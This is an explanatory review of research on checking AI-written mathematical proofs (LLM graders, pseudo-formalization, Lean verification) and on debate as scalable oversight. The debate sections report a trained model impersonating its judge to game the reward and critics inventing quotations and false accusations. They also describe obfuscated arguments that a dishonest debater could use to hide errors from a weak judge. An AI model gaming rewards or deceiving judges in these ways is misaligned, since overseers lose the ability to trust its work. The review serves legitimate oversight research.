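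Here the absurd conclusion reveals the error. In research, nobody knows beforehand whether the conclusion is true, and finding a false step in the proof does not show whether it is. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected papers whose authors had later disclosed an error. One author had repaired a lemma (an intermediate result) and left the main results unchanged, while another no longer knew whether the main result was true.

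AI systems often present the false step as common knowledge. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) discuss an attempt at a problem from First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished questions from mathematicians' own research. The model called a false claim "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it to the wrong answer. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each of which relied on at least one unjustified claim. A search for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", followed by an AI check, caught the problem in four of the proofs but missed it in the other four, which had no such phrase. In one of those four, the model had applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, the same error as in step 1 above.

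### Seven flawed proofs that GPT-5 accepted

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A weaker model, GPT-OSS, wrote the proofs, all of which contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 and accepted seven. The paper reports an accuracy of 87.2%, but 41 out of 48 is 85.4%. Because none of the proofs was correct, accuracy here is the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5 rejected, and the test did not measure how often it rejects correct ones.

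A hit rate of 85% is much less useful when correct proofs are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of accepted proofs that an expert must read for each correct one among them:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − H) / (p(1 − F))

p is the share of proofs that are correct, and H and F are again the hit rate and the false alarm rate. If GPT-5 never rejected a correct proof, the expert would read about 1.1 proofs for each correct one when half of all proofs are correct, and about 15 when one in a hundred is correct.

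If GPT-5's grading mistakes were independent, it would have a 98% chance of accepting at least one of 24 flawed proofs of the same problem. Generating many proofs and keeping those that pass therefore also selects for errors the grader overlooks.

Taking a majority vote over five gradings did not solve the problem, and neither did giving the grader a correct solution for comparison. Voting helps only when the grader is more likely to be right than wrong about a particular proof. A majority of five independent gradings accepts a flawed proof 6% of the time if each grading has a 20% chance of accepting it, but 68% of the time if that chance is 60%.

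A grader may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the proof. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, first used the same model to write and check proofs. The model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session.

### Agreement with human graders

The Open Proof Corpus is a collection of more than 3,000 AI-written proofs that people have marked as correct or incorrect. Mahdavi and colleagues report how often various graders gave the right verdict, judged by those labels:

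| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People (estimated) | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, majority of eight gradings | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% |
| o3 | 83.1% |
| Small text classifier | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| Keyword rule | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% |

The keyword rule rejects a proof if the problem mentions a triangle, and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains a row of three dashes. It works without checking the mathematics because the models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used dashes to separate sections. A grader can therefore score well on this test partly by recognising a topic or a style. Also, if people mislabel about one proof in ten, even a perfect grader would score only about 90%, so the test cannot distinguish among the best models.

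Qwen3-30B seems to have learned more about style than about mathematics from training on these labels. In a harder test, 23% of the proofs it accepted before training were correct, compared with 54% after. But on problems with numerical answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer hardly changed (60% before and 63% after). Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to detect features such as missing justifications.

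Newer models still agree with experts less than experts agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to olympiad problems, with each error meant to lose a set number of the seven marks. They measured agreement on the resulting 48 solutions with a statistic that penalises large differences in marks most heavily. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 with a correct solution and a marking scheme to refer to, and the best score without them was 0.53. Even with both aids, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 marks too many on average, and Kimi K2.5 gave 2.2 too many. These models were not the strongest available by late 2026.

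The evidence on reference solutions is mixed. They did not prevent GPT-5's mistakes. Ospanov and colleagues found that some smaller models agreed with the experts less when given a reference solution, and that these models often failed to follow it. But in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a reference solution let cheap models grade as accurately as leading ones.

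A stricter grader is not necessarily better. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a grading procedure that cut wrongly accepted proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. The procedure also led AI graders to reject more correct proofs, and their overall agreement with human graders did not improve.

### Grading each step against its stated assumptions

A grader reading a whole proof can pass over a false claim because the surrounding text looks rigorous. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried to prevent this with an AI agent that writes out each step in more detail and lists what the step relies on:

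- statements from the proof itself that still apply at that point, since an assumption made for one case lapses when the case ends;
- substantial results from elsewhere, each with a proof or a precise source and a note on why it applies;
- routine algebra and logic.

The agent marks a step as verified only when its derivation is complete and every outside result has support. It marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a specific fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem, and it then reconsiders whether the fault is real. It accepts the proof if it has verified every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress for five consecutive rounds. For the proof about √4, the agent would need a source for step 1. The theorem it would find covers only prime numbers, and 4 is not prime.

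Sun tested the agent on 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 10 of them flawed. A flawed proof counted as caught only if the grader also identified a faulty step. The results are averages over three runs:

| | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 | Correct proofs rejected, of 11 | Right verdicts, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 7.7 | 2.7 | 16 |
| Codex reading the whole proof | 8 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
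| Codex reading one sentence at a time | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Step-level agent, also using Codex | 10 | 3 | 18 |

The agent gave only as many correct verdicts as Codex reading one sentence at a time, although Sun presents the agent as clearly better than the alternatives. The agent caught one more flawed proof but rejected one more correct one, a difference too small to show which method is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to look for flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen First Proof material in training, which is possible because the solutions are public.

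The three false rejections came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. In two cases, the argument divided by matrix entries that specialists assume are positive, but that the stated conditions allow to be zero. Whether the agent was wrong to object depends on how much a proof may leave unstated.

Checking more steps also makes a false alarm more likely. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, it will reject 33% of correct 20-step proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they accepted a proof only if a model had approved every step. A larger share of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell. Sun's agent reconsiders each apparent flaw to limit false alarms.

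### Restating a proof in separate modules

Barkallah and colleagues use a method they call pseudo-formalization, which rewrites the proof before checking it. A model divides the proof into modules written in ordinary language, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument that leads from the premises to the conclusion. The model also records which modules rely on the conclusions of others. These dependencies may not form a loop, because that would make the proof circular. Definitions and assumptions can apply to a whole group of modules.

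The model then checks each module separately. It assumes that the conclusions of any other modules used there are correct, but checks that their premises hold wherever they are used. The module for step 1 of the √4 proof would have the premise "n is a whole number and n² is divisible by 4" and the conclusion "n is divisible by 4". A checker that reads only this module has a good chance of trying the counterexample n = 2.

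Finally, a model decides which objections are serious enough to count, since some concern only typos or harmless ambiguities. The procedure can run several times, and an objection in any run is enough to reject the proof. As with pooled reviewers, this catches more errors but adds false alarms.

One error the method caught was in a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution showed that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly took this to mean that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. Restating the proof put the earlier result directly beside the argument that misused it.

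Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with a model reading the original proof, on three sets of proofs:

- **Hard2Verify** has 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems, with every step labelled as right or wrong. After eight runs, both methods had found about 90% of the wrong steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.
- **ArxivMathGradingBench** has 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later disclosed. Pseudo-formalization found more of them, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40%. A reviewer got credit for naming the right lemma or theorem, whatever it said was wrong there.
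- **FirstProofGradingBench** has 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. Reviewers had to explain the error. In a single run, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary method, and the precision was nearly the same (77% and 76%).

The first two tests used GPT-5.4 mini and the third used the stronger GPT-5.5. The last result is the most relevant to small decisive errors because it required an explanation, but the difference is about three errors. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to estimate how often the method rejects a correct proof.

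A model that rewrites a flawed proof might fix the error without flagging the change, and the checker would then approve something the author never wrote. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences. Without this comparison, the method performed worse on Hard2Verify but still better than checking the original directly.

### Searching for errors and confirming them separately

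OSVerify, built by Nie and colleagues, splits the work between two models. The first examines the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts of it, and lists anything that might be wrong. The second classifies each suspected error as not real, minor or substantial. The system rejects the proof if the second model is confident enough that at least one error is substantial. The first model can therefore list many possible errors without each one leading to a rejection.

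This approach assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly observes that models that cannot locate an error can often correct it once they know where it is.

Nie and colleagues compared methods at a fixed false alarm rate, which prevents a method from looking better merely because it objects more often. These are the shares of flawed proofs that GPT-OSS-120B rejected when it could reject at most 5% of correct ones:

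| | Repeated voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The hit rate rose with more votes, then levelled off. The extra training taught the second model to tell substantial errors from minor and imaginary ones. This training helped most when no false rejections were allowed. Under that condition, OSVerify rejected 85.8% of the flawed proofs on Putnam100 with the training and none without it.

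The researchers chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a grader's own ability. They set the cut-offs using proofs whose correctness they knew, so a user setting one in advance might reject more than 5% of correct proofs. Experts would also still have a lot to read on research problems. If one proof in a hundred were correct, an expert would have to read about 68 accepted proofs to find one correct proof with voting, 45 with OSVerify and 40 after the extra training.

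OSVerify has also found naturally occurring errors that OpenAI's own models had overlooked in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it.

### Formal checking in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a relatively small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The kernel would reject the proof about √4 because no valid argument leads to step 1. Translating research into Lean used to take months or years of expert work, but Taylor (2026) reports in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians formally verify their own papers.

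Lean does not check whether the theorem it has verified is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the type ℕ, the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

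That mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, because a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes the theorem weaker is more dangerous, since the weaker theorem may have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Three other papers in the release, none with Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

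### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. People only had to read the statement of the theorem, because software could check the rest.

The hypothesis concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained a definition of it. It says that if the function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers, then the real part of s is 1/2. The negative even numbers are known zeros that the hypothesis leaves out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition, in which this condition excludes them:

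```
¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)
```

Changing one symbol here would have ruined the result. If ℕ were replaced with ℂ, the complex numbers, the condition would exclude every s, because n = −s/2 − 1 always satisfies the equation. The "hypothesis" would then apply to no zeros, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof the next day, after four checks:

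1. **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's definition. It also predates the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. Nobody had therefore written it to suit this proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
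3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's official kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof.

A statement could look correct but mean something else if somebody had altered the definitions it uses, such as that of the zeta function. Sutherland therefore compared all 8,322 Mathlib files used in the check with the official copies and found them identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed any other unproved claim.

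Other theorems are much harder to check in this way. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the Xena post's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because most mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false. The proof's existence would not rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

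The checking software can contain errors too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models helped expose bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026. Using several checkers reduces the risk, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. One of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false result. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner has not seen one try this unless explicitly asked.

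## Debate experiments in which a weaker judge checks a stronger model's answer

Software can check whether a Lean proof is valid, but most answers can't be checked this way, and a judge who couldn't have produced an answer may miss an error in it. Debate adds a second strong model, usually arguing for a different answer, to point out the error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed the method in 2018, assumed that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. If a long answer depends on one false step, the opposing model can identify that step, which leaves the judge much less to check.

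Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser but may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The paper adds that when people played the consultant, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

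### Hidden texts and errors in plain view

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known early success for debate. The debaters could read a passage from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues also used, but the judges could not. AI judges picked the right answer 48% of the time without a debate and 76% with one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

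These gains are weak evidence that debate helps a judge spot an error in plain view. A judge who has to choose between two answers without seeing the passage can do little but guess, so debaters help by supplying evidence from it. A developer reviewing the "goto fail" code had every relevant line on the screen and needed help noticing the error. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage.

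Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. This is a weak version of consultancy, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. If the consultant defended its own answers instead, that judge would be right as often as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues describe the benefits of debate in that study as weak or absent when nothing was hidden from the judge.

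### A critic that is allowed to agree

Elasky and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid both problems. A model called the proposer writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two then speak in two rounds, without seeing each other's speech from the current round. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the same solution with no critic present. No model has to defend a position it would not have chosen, and the judge always sees the whole problem and the whole solution.

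The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests determined whether a program was correct, and a grid counted as correct only if every cell was right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Debate's gain in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers |
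|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

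The gains for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair are indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about three to five points.

Macro-F1 is a score that a judge cannot inflate by approving everything. For the first Qwen pair, the published error rates imply roughly these verdicts per 1,000 programs:

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs rejected | 104 | 177 |
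| Wrong programs accepted | 160 | 87 |
| Correct programs accepted | 701 | 702 |
| Correct programs rejected | 35 | 34 |

F1 is calculated separately for each verdict:

F1 = 2 × right / (2 × right + wrongly given + missed)

Under consultancy, the judge correctly identified 104 wrong programs, missed another 160 and called 35 correct programs wrong. Its F1 was therefore 208/403, or 0.52, for "wrong" and 0.88 for "correct". Macro-F1, the plain average of the two, was 0.70 under consultancy and 0.83 under debate. A judge that accepted every program would be right 74% of the time, but its F1 for "wrong" would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.42.

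Debate raised this judge's hit rate from about 39% to 67% and left its false alarm rate at about 5%. Its sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.4 to 2.1, so it became better at telling wrong programs from correct ones, not merely stricter. The Claude judge's hit rate rose from about 30% to 53%, so even after a debate it accepted nearly half of the wrong grids.

### How the critic helped

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can draw attention to a small error. It gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree consists of the node itself and everything below it. The proposer's program began by ruling out impossible requests:

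```
if s < n or s > n * (n + 1) // 2:
```

The program's lower limit for the sum of subtree sizes is too low. The top node's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one, so the sum is at least 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and one easy case and approved the program. When the critic explained the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried n = 3 and s = 3, an input that neither debater had tested. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the program should have rejected that input. The program failed six of its ten hidden tests and may have had other faults.

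On the puzzles, the Gemini judge rejected far fewer correct grids when the proposer defended its answer unopposed than when the judge saw only the answer (0.8% of all answers instead of 10.8%), but it accepted more wrong ones (18.3% instead of 13.3%). The Claude judge changed in the same way. Judges that accepted a wrong grid had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and checked the grid against that rule instead of the examples. A critic could offer a different rule or point to an example that the proposer's rule didn't fit.

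The paper does not report how large the errors were. A single wrong cell makes a grid wrong, but in the puzzle that Elasky and colleagues discuss in detail, 165 cells were wrong. The experiment shows that debate can help with visible errors, but not how the benefit changes as the errors get smaller.

The results also depended on accurate labels. In an earlier experiment by the same team on another set of coding problems, BigCodeBench, debate appeared to make the judge accept 90% of wrong answers, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to unclear problem descriptions and faulty tests. One description asked for dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required nine dates for a ten-day period. The judge approved programs that returned ten, but they failed the test. Of the 1,140 problems, 646 had at least one suspected flaw.

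### One critique worked as well as a full debate

Rebuttals had no measurable effect on the judges' macro-F1. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full exchange or only the solution and the critic's first response. With the larger Qwen models, stopping after that response cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6.

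Adding a second consultant instead of a critic, with each consultant defending its own solution, did not significantly improve the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 and lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-4B judge. The benefit of debate therefore came from the critic's independent check of the solution, which is close to what CriticGPT does.

Part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from the judge's instructions. The original prompt for judging programs told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace an example itself. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while the score under debate hardly changed, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The sceptical instructions had apparently encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both debaters correctly approved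 a program, but the judge rejected it because a line would overwrite the end of a list when a variable was −1, a case that the line above ruled out. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate, but they did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions.

### When debate helps, judged from five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. The next table shows both conditions. The critic's lead is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution, calculated from the published error rates. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

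| Debaters | Critic's lead over the judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | about +19 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about +16 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about +12 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | about −6 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | about +1 point | 67% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking once a critic had commented. In one problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the program printed 4. The critic pointed to this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied with a table that listed a special rule for 0 that the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

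Five pairs are too few to establish the two conditions. A measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. In every pair, either both conditions held or neither did, so the data cannot show whether one would be enough. Debate helped both puzzle pairs but only one of the three programming pairs, so the type of task could also explain the results. The figures for checking are less certain than the error rates because they depend on Claude Opus's classifications of the judges' reasoning, which nobody compared with a person's.

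A further experiment better supports the condition about the critic's lead. The researchers kept the debates between the larger Qwen models but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, which had also been the critic. Debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and to 1.9 with the simpler instructions, a gain small enough that it could be chance. The stronger judge did much better than the original under consultancy but no better under debate. Only the judge changed, so differences between tasks or debaters cannot explain this result.

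Where debate worked, it brought the judge's macro-F1 to within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. The weaker judge is useful only if it can resist a critic that is mistaken or dishonest, and this experiment tested that only in part, because nobody had trained the critics to win. Some critics did make mistakes. One rejected a correct program after leaving out a line that updated a counter, and it repeated the calculation when the proposer pointed out the omission. Critics rejected correct solutions in 3% to 11% of all cases on programs, but in less than 2% on puzzles, where an invented objection is easier to check against the examples.

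### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

People may respond to debate differently from AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human decisions about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each question offered two statements. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then concluded that they weren't viable.

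Participants chose a statement, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read debates and stayed about the same among the 80 who questioned a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Most of the other participants answered a question related to the one debated or discussed the debate in a group.

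Most people who changed their minds after a debate switched to the true statement. The percentages imply that 19 people did so, while four switched to the false one. With a consultant, 16 switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one, and average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 even though accuracy didn't rise. The consultant had to defend the true statement in one session and the false one in another, so a persuasive consultant should mislead people about as often as it helps them. The result doesn't show how accurate people would be with a consultant that defended the statement it rated more likely to be true.

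The size of the improvement is uncertain. People in the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, which left them more room to improve. Their final accuracy was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could be due to chance. In two other groups, participants read a debate before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant, and the discussions added little. Combining three people's separate answers by majority vote worked better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%.

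AI judges gave mixed results. Among those given no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop may be due to chance. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to gain than people did. The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate tended to strengthen whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been given.

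This experiment tested whether debate corrects mistaken beliefs, not whether it exposes small errors. The judges chose between competing claims about the world instead of looking for a fault in a piece of work. As in the experiments with hidden passages, much of what they needed was information they didn't have. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

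### Training with debate

The experiments so far used debate only to judge finished answers. A developer could use the judge's verdicts as a reward in training, which would give both debaters a reason to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, which trained a model to satisfy a weaker judge, included a version with debate.

One model learned to solve mathematics problems as "Alice" and criticise the solutions as "Bob". The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the effect of the training.

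Without debate, the model learned to exploit the judge, a form of reward hacking, by writing passages that impersonated it. About 90% of the model's solutions contained such passages by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Debate prevented these impersonations and kept the reliability of the judge's verdicts roughly steady for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while a model rewarded for answers known to be right reached 77.3%. Accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it. This stability may matter more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

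Some of the delay in reward hacking may reflect slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. However, slower learning does not easily explain why the debate version also reached a higher peak.

Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They consider reward hacking the likely outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. A length limit is a particular drawback when the error is small, because showing why one inconspicuous step is wrong can take more words than making a confident false objection. Bob also stopped conceding that correct solutions were correct, even when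 instructed to, because it was rewarded only for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong.

When the judge could not reason at length, Bob used cruder tactics, such as inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the problem. Allowing Alice a rebuttal kept this weaker judge more reliable and improved Alice's accuracy, but made no difference to the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not learned to bluff. Rebuttals probably matter more when critics have a reason to invent errors and the judge cannot easily check for itself.

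Finding an error was also easier than convincing the judge of it. In a separate test, the researchers used the known answers to train Bob on a fixed set of solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately, but improved slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. So a critic may find a subtle error and still fail to get the answer rejected.

Because the reward depended only on the final answer, the training did not test whether debate exposes a false step in a solution whose final answer is correct. Elasky and colleagues saw this problem in trial debates on mathematics. In one, the proposer claimed without proof that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic accepted the claim and checked only the arithmetic that followed. The benchmark counted the solution as correct because the final answer was right. The researchers left mathematics out of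 their main experiment for this reason.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If a weak judge has trouble deciding between two skilled opponents, the models could try to resolve the disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two different models answer difficult multiple-choice questions and kept 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. In each turn, each model identified the crux, the premise or step that divided them, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker model then read the discussion and gave the final answer.

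The judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this method, compared with 49.2% after debates in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. The advantage depended on the models:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
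| Always choosing the better model's answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

For the pair of GPT-4o and Claude, reading two separate arguments worked better than either kind of discussion. Always taking the answer of the model that did better on each set of questions would have scored 64.6% averaged over both pairs, slightly more than collaborative resolution. This rule is impractical when nobody knows which model is better, but the comparison shows that discussion added little. When the researchers used stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude, collaboration lost its advantage over debate.

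The method reduces the judge's work mainly by leaving it fewer disagreements to settle. The two models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and in the published breakdown the judge adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. In more than a third of all the questions, that shared answer was wrong because the model that had been right conceded. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap". A small error that persuades both models would pass in the same way, because neither would point it out to the judge. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are honest, and acknowledge that a deceptive model could defeat both this method and debate.

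## A debate rule that penalises arguments one false claim could overturn

Debate works best when the critic can find the error and show it to the judge. A dishonest debater can prevent this by making an argument in which neither side knows which part is false. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this happened when people debated physics problems, and they called it the obfuscated arguments problem. Under a debate protocol published in October 2026, debaters lose if a hidden error could easily overturn their arguments.

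### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller factors. A dishonest debater who denies this can split the denial into two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't say which. A debater who could always tell which range contained a factor could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

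A judge might spot the problem in this example, since testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The problem was harder to spot in the physics arguments. To build one, a debater picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater eventually has enough false premises to defend it, without knowing which ones they are.

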